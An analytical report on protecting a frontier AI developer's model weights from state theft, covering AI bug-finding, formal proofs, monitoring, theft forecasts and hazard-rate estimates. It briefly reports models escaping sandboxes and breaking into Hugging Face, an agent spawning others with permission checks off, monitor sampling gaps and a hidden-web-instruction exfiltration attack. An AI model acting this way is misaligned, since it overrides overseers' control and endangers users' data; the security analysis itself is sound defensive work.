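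Outsiders disagree about how much the program has achieved. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. That comparison is too harsh, because the larger number appears to count what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, which are all the possible flaws the model flagged, before anyone checked them. The ledger probably also misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

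VulnCheck has better evidence that unchecked reports waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves the checking to them, and rated another six as low severity. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. It takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

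Fixes come faster when the organization that finds a flaw also owns the code. In three weeks, companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious and how many remain. Developer A could also use AI to find and fix flaws in the code it writes. But the security of its weights also depends on operating systems, network equipment and cloud software made by other companies. Those companies have to fix the flaws in their products, and Developer A's staff then have to install the fixes.

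Suppose a thief has to get through three layers of software. Each layer has 20 usable flaws, and the thief has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each flaw.

| Flaws fixed in each layer | Chance of getting through one layer | Chance of getting through all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 68% |
| 10 of 20 | 65% | 28% |
| 18 of 20 | 19% | 0.7% |

If Developer A's model finds 18 flaws in each layer but suppliers fix only 10 of them, the thief still has more than a one in four chance of getting through. The table also shows why fixing flaws works best alongside several independent layers. Even with 18 of 20 flaws fixed, a thief facing a single layer would have a 19 percent chance.

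### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that software can't misbehave in some specified way, and a computer checks every step. Testing can find flaws but can't rule them out. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the method is now practical for far more software.

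The project started from fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds a library many varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted existing test programs into formal statements that no input causes a crash. Claude then had to prove each statement about the compiled code, which is what the chip runs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

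The proofs cover 239 entry points, where a test program passes data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never establish this, because even a 10-byte input has more than a trillion trillion possible values.

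The guarantee doesn't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use. It also applies to a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design that few data-center servers use, and it assumes that the real chip behaves like the model. And a program can do the wrong thing without crashing, such as accepting a forged version of the certificate that identifies a website. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge such certificates.

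Some newer proofs reduce these gaps. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published specification, a stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash. Later in October, two security companies published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86 chips, which are much more common in data centers than RISC-V chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is also harder to model.

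*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the software should do. Developer A might want a proof that nobody can read the weights without two approvals. Someone would have to define an approval precisely, and even then the proof would not stop a careless colleague from giving one.

Developer A doesn't need to verify everything, though. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk candidates for verification. The software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, or that counts outgoing data, could be much smaller than that. If it were proven correct, and the chip and system beneath it behaved as the proof assumed, even a state with a large stock of zero-days would have to find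 another way in.

### Watching activity and reducing access

AI can also read far more records than people can. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 900 years. But Anthropic ran this search after the models had got out. If Developer A searched as thoroughly after a theft, it would learn what it had lost but would not get the weights back.

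Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a newer system that works in real time. If a model tries to escape a test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Routine monitoring covers much less. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's internal monitors sampled 25 percent of the high-impact actions by common coding agents but only 0.2 percent of most other traffic in which models used tools. At the lower rate, if an agent took 100 suspicious actions, there would be an 82 percent chance that the monitor sampled none of them. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

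People still have to act on the warnings. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. *OpenAI's Hidden Recorder Case* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that AI helped investigators, but staff had to find the recorder first.

A developer can also give fewer people access. In a company-wide effort that began in April, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. By late November, the company had introduced restricted clusters for sensitive models.

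AI makes it easier to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, because an agent can run an experiment where the weights are stored and return only the results. At Dean's assumed rate of compromise, reducing access from 200 people to 20 would cut the chance of at least one compromised insider from 63 to 10 percent. But the agents that replace those people also need permissions, and a thief might be able to trick them.

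### How long the head start lasts

Early access lets a defender fix a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it. The flaw is exposed only if the fix takes longer than the head start:

exposed time = time to find, fix and install − head start

A small delay in getting fixes installed can undo most of the benefit of early access to a stronger model. Suppose a stronger model arrives every four months and reveals a new batch of flaws in a supplier's product, and attackers get an equally good model six months after the supplier does. If the supplier gets its fixes installed within six months, attackers never get to use the flaws. If it takes eight months, each batch is exposed for two months, so attackers have flaws to use half the time. If it takes ten, they always do.

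Developer A has the longest head start on its own model because it can use the model before any partner. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, it merged that program with another into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Wider access helps more defenders but also gives attackers more credentials to steal, such as the key that contractors obtained in April.

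Security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the head start is large. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds software flaws better than other models, and criticizes Anthropic for not releasing details. If he is right, attackers can find many of the same flaws with models they already have. Mozilla's results suggest a real difference between Mythos and Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Even a large head start does little to help defenders against a state whose human experts found the flaw years ago. AI could still help by finding flaws for suppliers to fix, since each fix may remove one from the state's stockpile.

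Suppliers can lose the head start even when defenders find the flaws first. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported in November that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems. The software uses a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, and some of it comes from Amazon Web Services. Companies had fixed the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately still had no fix. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

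Growth inside a developer has a similar effect. Anthropic says it began its spring security effort because "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". It cited how fast it was adding infrastructure, its growing use of autonomous agents, and a model valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Each new data center adds machines that need every security fix, and a setting that is safe in one data center may be unsafe in another.

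An agent with broad permissions can give a thief a way around these defenses. Meserole warns against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A thief could hide instructions in a web page that tell an agent reading it to send out the data it can access. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack but makes the agent less useful.

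The Anthropic agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster shows how such permissions can build up unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions had caused it to start other agents with permission checks turned off. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better permission systems for agents as the third most important need in AI security, ahead of hardware that protects weights while a model runs.

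### Comparing the two sides

| Indicator | Latest figures | Side it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws against fixing them | Two of the zero-days that OpenAI's models exploited in July fell on one day; by late November maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws in Anthropic's tally | Offense |
| Gap between restricted and open-weight models in hacking | GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude models 4 to 7 months older; Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models | Defense, while the gap lasts |
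| Time to build SL4 or SL5 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3; the SL5 Task Force wants companies able to build SL5 within six months of deciding to, but only by 2028 or 2029 | Offense |
| Rate of model progress | Three versions of Mythos between April and November 2026 | Offense, unless fixes speed up too |
| Machine-checked software | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and a first complete proof for an x86 program | Defense, slowly |

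The row on the open-weight gap is the least certain. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a newer open model, is as capable as Mythos, but this is an opinion rather than a test result. If it is correct, attackers already have a model as capable as one that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release without extra safeguards.

The effect of faster progress depends on who benefits first. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the November version is better at finding flaws. Defenders with access can use it immediately, but each better model adds to a backlog of flaws that people already struggle to clear. Meserole points out that progress has been fairly predictable. Early in 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 to 87 percent within a year, and the leading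 models reached about 80. Defenders could use such forecasts to prepare fixes and hire staff before the next model arrives.

The SL5 row matters most for Developer A because software updates can't replace the buildings and chips that SL5 requires. If Developer A began its 24 months in December 2026, it would reach SL5 in about month 19 at the earliest on the task force's schedule.

### Defense in the long run, offense in the transition

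Anthropic expects models like Mythos to eventually make software much safer, because developers will catch flaws before they release their code. One fix can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to keep finding new flaws. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further, suggesting that AI-written proofs could end the race to patch. Galois works on formal verification, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the October results make the view more plausible than it was a year earlier.

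This optimistic view depends on AI removing flaws faster than it adds them. AI writes a growing share of new software, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that this can speed up the release of vulnerable code. Fixes also have to reach the machines that need them, and the agenda notes that cost, integration and staff shortages can delay them.

Anthropic itself thinks the interim is risky, because models now find flaws quickly while people still fix them slowly. One can consistently believe that offense leads now and that defense will win later. The NCSC's report of more AI-assisted attacks since September fits the first belief, and the proofs support the second.

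Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of the usual 90, to fix serious flaws before it publishes the details. This may push well-staffed companies to patch sooner, but attackers could learn about a flaw before a volunteer with hundreds of reports waiting has fixed it.

Developer A has to protect its weights during this transition. If it faced a 3 percent chance of theft each month for a year and then became perfectly secure, there would be a 31 percent chance that its weights had been stolen during that year. The improved security would protect later versions of the model but would not retrieve a copy already stolen.

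### Thefts that need no software flaw

An access system with no software flaws will still give the weights to an employee who has permission to take them. Faster patching doesn't stop a bribed employee from using that permission, or anyone from carrying a drive out of the building.

Suppose Developer A has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights to outside hackers over 24 months, and an independent 15 percent chance of losing them to insiders or physical theft. Its combined chance of losing them is 32 percent. If AI cuts the risk from outside hackers to 5 percent, the combined chance falls to 19 percent. Even if AI stopped every outside hacker, the combined chance would still be 15 percent.

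AI-driven fixes help against insiders with limited access, who may need a software flaw to reach the weights. They help much less against an administrator who can already read the weights file or a technician who can open the server.

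## Estimating the chance that a state steals a frontier model in time

A single probability of theft has to cover bribed administrators and technicians with physical access to the servers, as well as hackers. Nobody can calculate it from past thefts, because none have been confirmed. Developer A can still define the question precisely, look at forecasts on similar questions, and build an estimate from a monthly risk.

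### Fixing the question

"Will a state steal a frontier model?" is too vague to assign a probability to. Developer A has to decide which states and which model count, how much of the file must be copied, whether the theft must be discovered, and what the deadline is. If its 24 months start in December 2026, a suitable question is whether any foreign state will, by December 2028, copy enough of the weights of Developer A's best research model to run it, even if nobody learns of the theft.

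These choices can change the answer severalfold. If five American developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing a model to a state, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. A forecast about "a US company" can therefore be four times as high as one for a particular company. The answer also depends on how much must be taken to count as theft. A heavily compressed copy should count because it runs, but half of the file usually shouldn't.

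The hardest choice is whether to count secret thefts. Developer A loses exclusive control whether or not the theft is revealed, but a forecasting site has to settle its questions from public evidence, so its questions can only cover thefts that somebody reveals. Manifold, where people bet play money, has a carefully worded example, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*. The thief must be a sophisticated actor connected to Russia, and the victim must earn more than $500 million a year. The thief must get the finished weights or a version from at least 70 percent of the way through training. An authoritative source, such as a government, must then publicly name Russian actors before 2030.

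Each condition lowers the probability. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that some state steals frontier weights before 2030, a 30 percent chance that the theft becomes public and somebody names the culprit by then, and a 20 percent chance that the culprit is Russia. The chance of all three would be under 4 percent. The market stood at 50 percent, but only about three people had traded on it, so that figure is very weak evidence.

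Loose wording causes the opposite problem. A question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* covers weights "stolen or leaked" from any frontier lab's AI system before 2030, so it could resolve yes if one employee carelessly uploaded an old model.

### What forecasters have published

The most cited estimate comes from a November 2024 workshop on AI security in Berkeley, whose results Dean published with the AI 2027 security forecast. More recent figures come from forecasting sites. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* covers thefts that a company admits to. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* is about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, so it concerns copying by a model rather than by a state. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also made a prediction in *AI predictions for 2027*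 (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comments on theft while forecasting when AI will automate AI research.

| Source | Date | What the estimate covers | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll in Dean | November 2024 | A state actor "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 27 workshop participants | 21 agreed, 4 were neutral, 2 disagreed |
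| Manifold | May 2026 | Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that a cyberattack took a proprietary model's weights | About 36 traders | 41% |
| Metaculus | After July 2026 | Confirmation before 2027 that the models in the Hugging Face incident copied out any OpenAI weights | 14 forecasters | 7% |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights of a closed frontier model within a year | The report's own prediction | Yes, with no probability |
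| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | China could steal a superhuman AI researcher that a company trains in the near future | The forecasters themselves | "Probably" the training recipe, "maybe even" the weights |

None of these estimates covers a single developer over Developer A's 24 months. The workshop poll comes closest, because its wording also covers undiscovered thefts.

In the poll, 78 percent of the participants thought theft more likely than not, or something like it. That doesn't mean the chance of theft is 78 percent, since all 21 of them could have had 55 percent in mind. If "most likely" means a 50 percent chance over the 61 months from the poll to the end of 2029, the monthly risk is about 1.1 percent. If it means 80 percent, the monthly risk is about 2.6 percent. Both figures are for all American developers together. If Developer A were one of four equally attractive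 targets, its monthly risk would be 0.3 to 0.7 percent, though the company with the best model probably attracts more than an equal share.

The sample is also small. Even if the 27 people had been chosen at random from security experts, the true level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 89 percent. They were instead attendees of an AI security workshop, who probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues do and may also know more about it.

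Manifold's 41 percent looks too high for a different reason. With seven months left, it implied about a 7 percent chance each month that someone would steal weights and the company would disclose it. Commenters on the market, some of them bots, argued for 18 to 25 percent, because an attack would have to reach the weights specifically and companies have reasons to stay quiet. By early December no company had announced such a theft. That alone doesn't discredit the forecast, which left a 59 percent chance of no announcement. But it would be unwise to plan around the implied monthly risk.

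The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, and 48 percent of them came true in full. That rate is an unreliable guide to this prediction, because the list mixes safe predictions with bold ones, and only two of the ten most recently graded came fully true.

Figures from bigger panels can be misleading for estimating the chance of theft. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. A state quietly copying Developer A's weights and using them for research would not count as such an event.

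Lifland and colleagues give their estimate in words rather than as a number. It covers whether China will be able to steal a frontier model, not whether it would try.

### AI 2027's forecast and how its 2026 part has held up

Dean's forecast, published in April 2025, is the most detailed account of when a theft might happen. It follows two fictional companies, a leading American one and a Chinese rival, through December 2027. The American company's weight security is at level 2 until 2026 and reaches level 3 by the end of that year. China, about six months behind, steals the American company's best model in early 2027. The US government then helps the company reach level 4 by August and level 5 by December.

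The theft happens when it does because, by early 2027, the American model speeds up AI research enough to be worth a major operation, while the company's defenses are still built to stop criminals rather than states.

The forecast gives no probability for this theft. It describes one path in detail, partly by adjusting expert opinion to fit the story. Ten participants in a January 2025 poll gave a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft in under a month. Dean raised this slightly and had the government find out in time. The same group gave a 41.5 percent chance that a data center on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028, and Dean raised that too. Each adjustment is defensible in a world where AI progress is very fast. But in a group of ten, one person changing an estimate from 20 to 80 percent shifts the average by six points, so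 neither result could have supported a firm date.

The theft isn't due yet. The parts of the forecast that cover 2026 can be compared with what is known in early December:

| Forecast for 2026 | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company reaches level 3 for weights by December | RAND reportedly puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Nearly right, slightly optimistic |
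| China starts merging its AI companies into one national effort around mid-year | In September American agencies accused six separate Chinese companies of distillation, and Moonshot still publishes its weights | No public sign of it |
| By December AI can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five about five hours | By July two models could consistently take over simulated networks, one of which would take human experts about 20 hours | About right, perhaps too cautious |
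| The largest models take up 8 terabytes | Elon Musk's figure for Grok-5 implies 6 terabytes at one byte per weight | Probably somewhat high |
| No theft of the leader's weights before 2027 | No confirmed theft | Impossible to score |

The security row matters most. Dean expected the leading company to end 2026 unable to count on stopping a state, and that seems to be what happened. The hacking row is less certain, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The merger in China has not happened, so no single Chinese project has an obvious claim on a stolen model, but Chinese companies have also had less state help with security than in the scenario.

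The expected date of the theft depends on the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75 percent in July. If "early 2027" means February, the scenario placed the theft 22 months after its publication. At 75 percent of the pace, the theft would take 29 months and happen in September 2027. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. By that measure, a model as useful to a thief as the fictional one would have existed around September 2026. The two measures give dates a year apart, and both come from people who worked on AI 2027.

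### From a monthly risk to a total

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. It lets Developer A start with a smaller question, namely the chance that a state completes a theft in a given month. If that chance is *h*, the chance of theft within *n* months follows in the same way as the chance of a compromised insider among *n* people:

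1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For Developer A this gives the following results:

| Monthly risk | Chance of theft in 12 months | Chance of theft in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 21% |
| 3% | 31% | 52% |
| 3% for 12 months, then 0.5% | 31% | 35% |

The last row multiplies the chances of getting through each year without a theft, 0.97<sup>12</sup> and 0.995<sup>12</sup>, to get a 65 percent chance of no theft over the two years, or a 35 percent chance of theft. Most of that risk comes from the first year. Making the same improvement after 6 months instead of 12 would lower the chance of theft to 24 percent, and making it after 18 months would raise it to 44 percent.

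The rate also gives a rough estimate of how much exclusive use Developer A can expect to lose. At 1 percent a month, it loses on average about 3 of its 24 months, because a theft would most likely happen partway through or not at all. At 3 percent, it loses about 7.

Multiplying survival chances like this assumes that the risk in each month is independent, but real attempts share causes. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Developer A has a hidden weakness that exposes it to a 6 percent risk of theft every month, and that otherwise it faces no risk. The average monthly risk is still 3 percent, but the chance of theft over 24 months is 39 percent instead of 52. If the weakness exists, the first theft will probably come early, so the later months add little to the overall chance.

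Dependence can also make later months riskier than early ones. A state that has spent a year getting a program onto Developer A's network keeps that progress in month 13. A constant rate would then overstate the risk in the early months and understate it later, when the model is probably more valuable.

### Choosing a rate

Under Dean's standard, a security grade means a 95 percent chance of stopping attackers of the matching class for two months, or a theft risk of about 2.5 percent a month if such an attacker is always trying. But Developer A's SL3 grade covers only criminals and insiders, so it gives no rate for a state. State operations are more likely to succeed, but they take longer and there may be fewer of them.

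One AI safety researcher has interpreted SL5 as an 80 to 90 percent chance that even a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights over two years, which is a monthly risk of 0.4 to 0.9 percent if spread evenly. A commenter with a background in formal security replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against such an operation for that long. Even if the researcher's more hopeful view is right, a developer at SL3 facing the same operation should assume a monthly risk above 0.9 percent.

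A grade describes the defenses an assessor saw on one date, so it can mislead if, for example, Developer A adds a weaker data center the following month.

Motive determines how often states try. If two state operations a year target Developer A's weights and each has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the four operations over 24 months give a 34 percent chance of theft, equivalent to about 1.7 percent a month. If each operation had a 25 percent chance, the 24-month chance would be 68 percent. If states mounted only one operation in those 24 months, with a 10 percent chance of success, the monthly equivalent would be about 0.4 percent.

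A strong motive to steal a model doesn't prove that a state will try, since the state may prefer distillation or wait for a better model. Estimates of motive also need updating for each new model, because an operation that wasn't worthwhile in 2025 may be by 2027.

The absence of a publicly known theft is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose Developer A considers monthly theft risks of 0.5, 1 and 3 percent equally likely. Averaging the three totals over its 24 months gives a 28 percent chance of theft. Now suppose a comparable developer faced the same risk over the previous two years and has had no publicly known theft. If a theft had a 25 percent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of news lowers the estimate only to 27 percent. Even if that chance were 90 percent, the estimate would fall only to 25 percent. If Developer A assumed that no reported theft meant no theft,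 it would choose the lowest rate on almost no evidence.

Developer A may also overestimate the chance of theft if it counts every past intrusion as a likely theft of weights, since most known intrusions yielded only documents or email.

For a developer at SL3 with a research model that a capable state wants, a monthly theft risk of 1 to 3 percent seems reasonable. Over 24 months, that is a 21 to 52 percent chance. The lower end applies if states mount few serious operations or if limits on outgoing data work fairly well. The upper end is close to what the less cautious reading of the workshop poll gives for all American developers combined, so it makes sense mainly for the company whose model states most want to steal. An estimate much below 1 percent is reasonable only if there is reason to think that states aren't trying, or if the developer has defenses that no leading developer is known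 to have.

### How much time there is

Developer A chose 24 months, but AI progress may leave less time than that. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. On November 10, 2026, all of them expected this to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

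They inferred from METR's study of Anthropic, their main evidence, that AI itself has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Their existing model, restricted to runs that match the new figure, gave a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and other methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

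The forecast deserves some caution because it moved quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of software engineering at AI companies, had already shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November forecast, even the group's fastest model run gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up the group now thinks has happened. Dean is also one of the November forecasters, so the horizon in that forecast isn't independent of the AI 2027 security forecast.

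In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects slightly slower progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly less than 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, the median respondent's best guess for artificial general intelligence was 2032, and the median date for 90 percent confidence was 2040. Artificial general intelligence isn't quite the same milestone as a superhuman AI researcher, but the respondents' timeline is clearly much longer.

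The survey's later date should probably get less weight. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Forecasters may not make the same error again, but their record is a reason not to treat the later date as the safe assumption.

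Full automation of AI research may also come some time before AI is catastrophically dangerous. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding as strong evidence for earlier automation but still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress afterwards. In that case, the window could stay open for months or more after a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

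A shorter window doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance of theft, because the progress that shortens it also makes the model more valuable to a thief. At 1 percent a month, Developer A faces a 21 percent chance of theft over 24 months and 11 percent over 12. If the monthly risk doubles to 2 percent, the chance over 12 months is about 22 percent, and if it triples to 3 percent, the chance is 31 percent.

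### When something else ends the window first

Theft can end the period of useful controlled use only if nothing else has ended it first. A rival might train a dangerous model of its own, an open-weight model might catch up with Developer A's, or a government might take over the project. A later theft could still do harm, but the period of useful controlled use would already be over. An estimate that ignores these competing events attributes losses to theft that would have happened anyway.

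With constant rates, the chance that theft comes first within *n* months is

*h* ÷ (*h* + *k*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*h* + *k*)*n*</sup>)

Here *h* is the monthly rate of theft, *k* is the combined monthly rate of everything else that could close the window, and e is about 2.718. The fraction is theft's share of the total rate, and the part in brackets is the chance that anything closes the window within *n* months. The formula treats the risk as continuous, so its results can differ from those of the monthly calculation by about one percentage point.

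Suppose theft has a rate of 1 percent a month and all other events that would close the window have a combined rate of 4 percent. The chance that something closes the window within 24 months is then 70 percent. Theft accounts for one fifth of the total rate, so the chance that it comes first is 14 percent. The chance that something else comes first is 56 percent, and the chance that the window stays open is 30 percent. Without the competing events, the chance of theft within 24 months would be 21 percent.

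We can estimate *k* roughly from published forecasts if we assume that the window closes when AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks, and that this happens at a constant rate. Lifland and colleagues give a range for the chance of this by the end of 2027, 13 months away, which implies a rate of about 3.3 percent a month at the low end and 8.1 percent at the high end. The IST survey, read loosely as a 50 percent chance by the end of 2032, implies about 0.9 percent a month.

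| When the window would otherwise close | Theft first, at 1% a month | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% chance by the end of 2027 | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 35% chance by the end of 2027 | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| 50% chance by the end of 2032 | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| Nothing else closes it | 21% | 38% | 52% |

If Developer A's monthly risk is 2 percent, the chance that a state steals the model while the window is still open is roughly 20 to 25 percent under either of the faster horizons. If the monthly risk could be anywhere from 1 to 3 percent, the chance ranges from 10 to 37 percent.

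Holding *k* constant is crude, because the danger of the window closing almost certainly grows as AI improves. If most of that danger comes late in the 24 months, a theft has more time to happen first, and the figures for the faster horizons are somewhat too low.

The two rates also tend to rise together, so Developer A shouldn't pick a row and a column separately. Slow progress might go with a 1 percent monthly risk of theft, which gives a 19 percent chance that theft closes the window. Very fast progress might go with a 3 percent monthly risk, which gives a 25 percent chance even though the window is much shorter.

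## What a thief could do with a stolen research model

A state that steals Developer A's weights while the window is still open has only a file. For the theft to close the window, four things have to be true:

1. The thief can run the model.
2. The thief can remove the model's safeguards, or doesn't need to.
3. The thief can use the model for research or harm at a scale that matters.
4. The thief can do this before better models or defenses make the stolen one obsolete.

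The first two are close to certain for a capable state, so nearly all the doubt is about the last two. The third covers two dangers. A thief could use the model for break-ins or surveillance and do serious harm while Developer A continued its research. The window for controlled use closes only if the thief builds something more dangerous with the model, and then loses control of it or uses it to cause a catastrophe.

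### Running the model

Developer A's model fits on two large servers. A thief can work out much of its architecture from the weights file. As a forum answer to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out, such a file lists its blocks of numbers by size and often by name.

A state that stole the model would want to run thousands of copies, so it would need engineers who have run models this large. China has such engineers. According to Tunguz, in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights. Both models are bigger than Developer A's.

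Chinese chips are more of an obstacle. Epoch AI describes the software for them as unstable and poorly documented and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models.

### Seven percent of the chips

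Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is also about 7 percent of the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic used for all purposes at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

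Suppose a thief has 7 percent of Developer A's computing power. Each copy of the model runs on a fixed group of chips, so adding more groups allows more copies but doesn't make any copy faster. If Developer A can run 100,000 copies, the thief can run about 7,000 at the same speed. If poor software wasted a third of the chips' capacity, the thief could run fewer than 5,000.

A government could run a stolen model in more than one data center. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That would put the total at about 2 million, compared with the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone was using. Many Chinese companies share those chips, but a government that took a quarter of them for a stolen model would have had about 29 percent as much computing power as OpenAI.

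It is harder to say how much a shortage of chips slows research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Its research goes only four times faster, because extra coding labor has diminishing returns and other parts of the work limit the pace. If additional copies add so little, a thief with far fewer copies may be slowed by less than the difference in copies. But experiments need chips too, and the Chinese thief in the same scenario, with half the leader's computing, works at half its pace. The next table therefore shows two cases, one in which the pace of research is proportional to computing and one in which it is proportional to the square root of computing.

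| Thief's share of Developer A's computing | Copies, if Developer A runs 100,000 | Time to do six months of Developer A's research, if pace is proportional | Time if pace follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (one site like Horinger) | 7,000 | 86 months | 23 months |
| 29% (a quarter of a country's chips) | 29,000 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 50% (the ratio in *AI 2027*) | 50,000 | 12 months | 8 months |

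If Developer A's model is six months of full-speed research away from something catastrophic, a thief with a single site would need almost all of the 24 months even in the faster case. If the model is one month away, the same thief would need 4 to 14 months. The danger therefore depends as much on how advanced the stolen model is as on how many chips the thief has.

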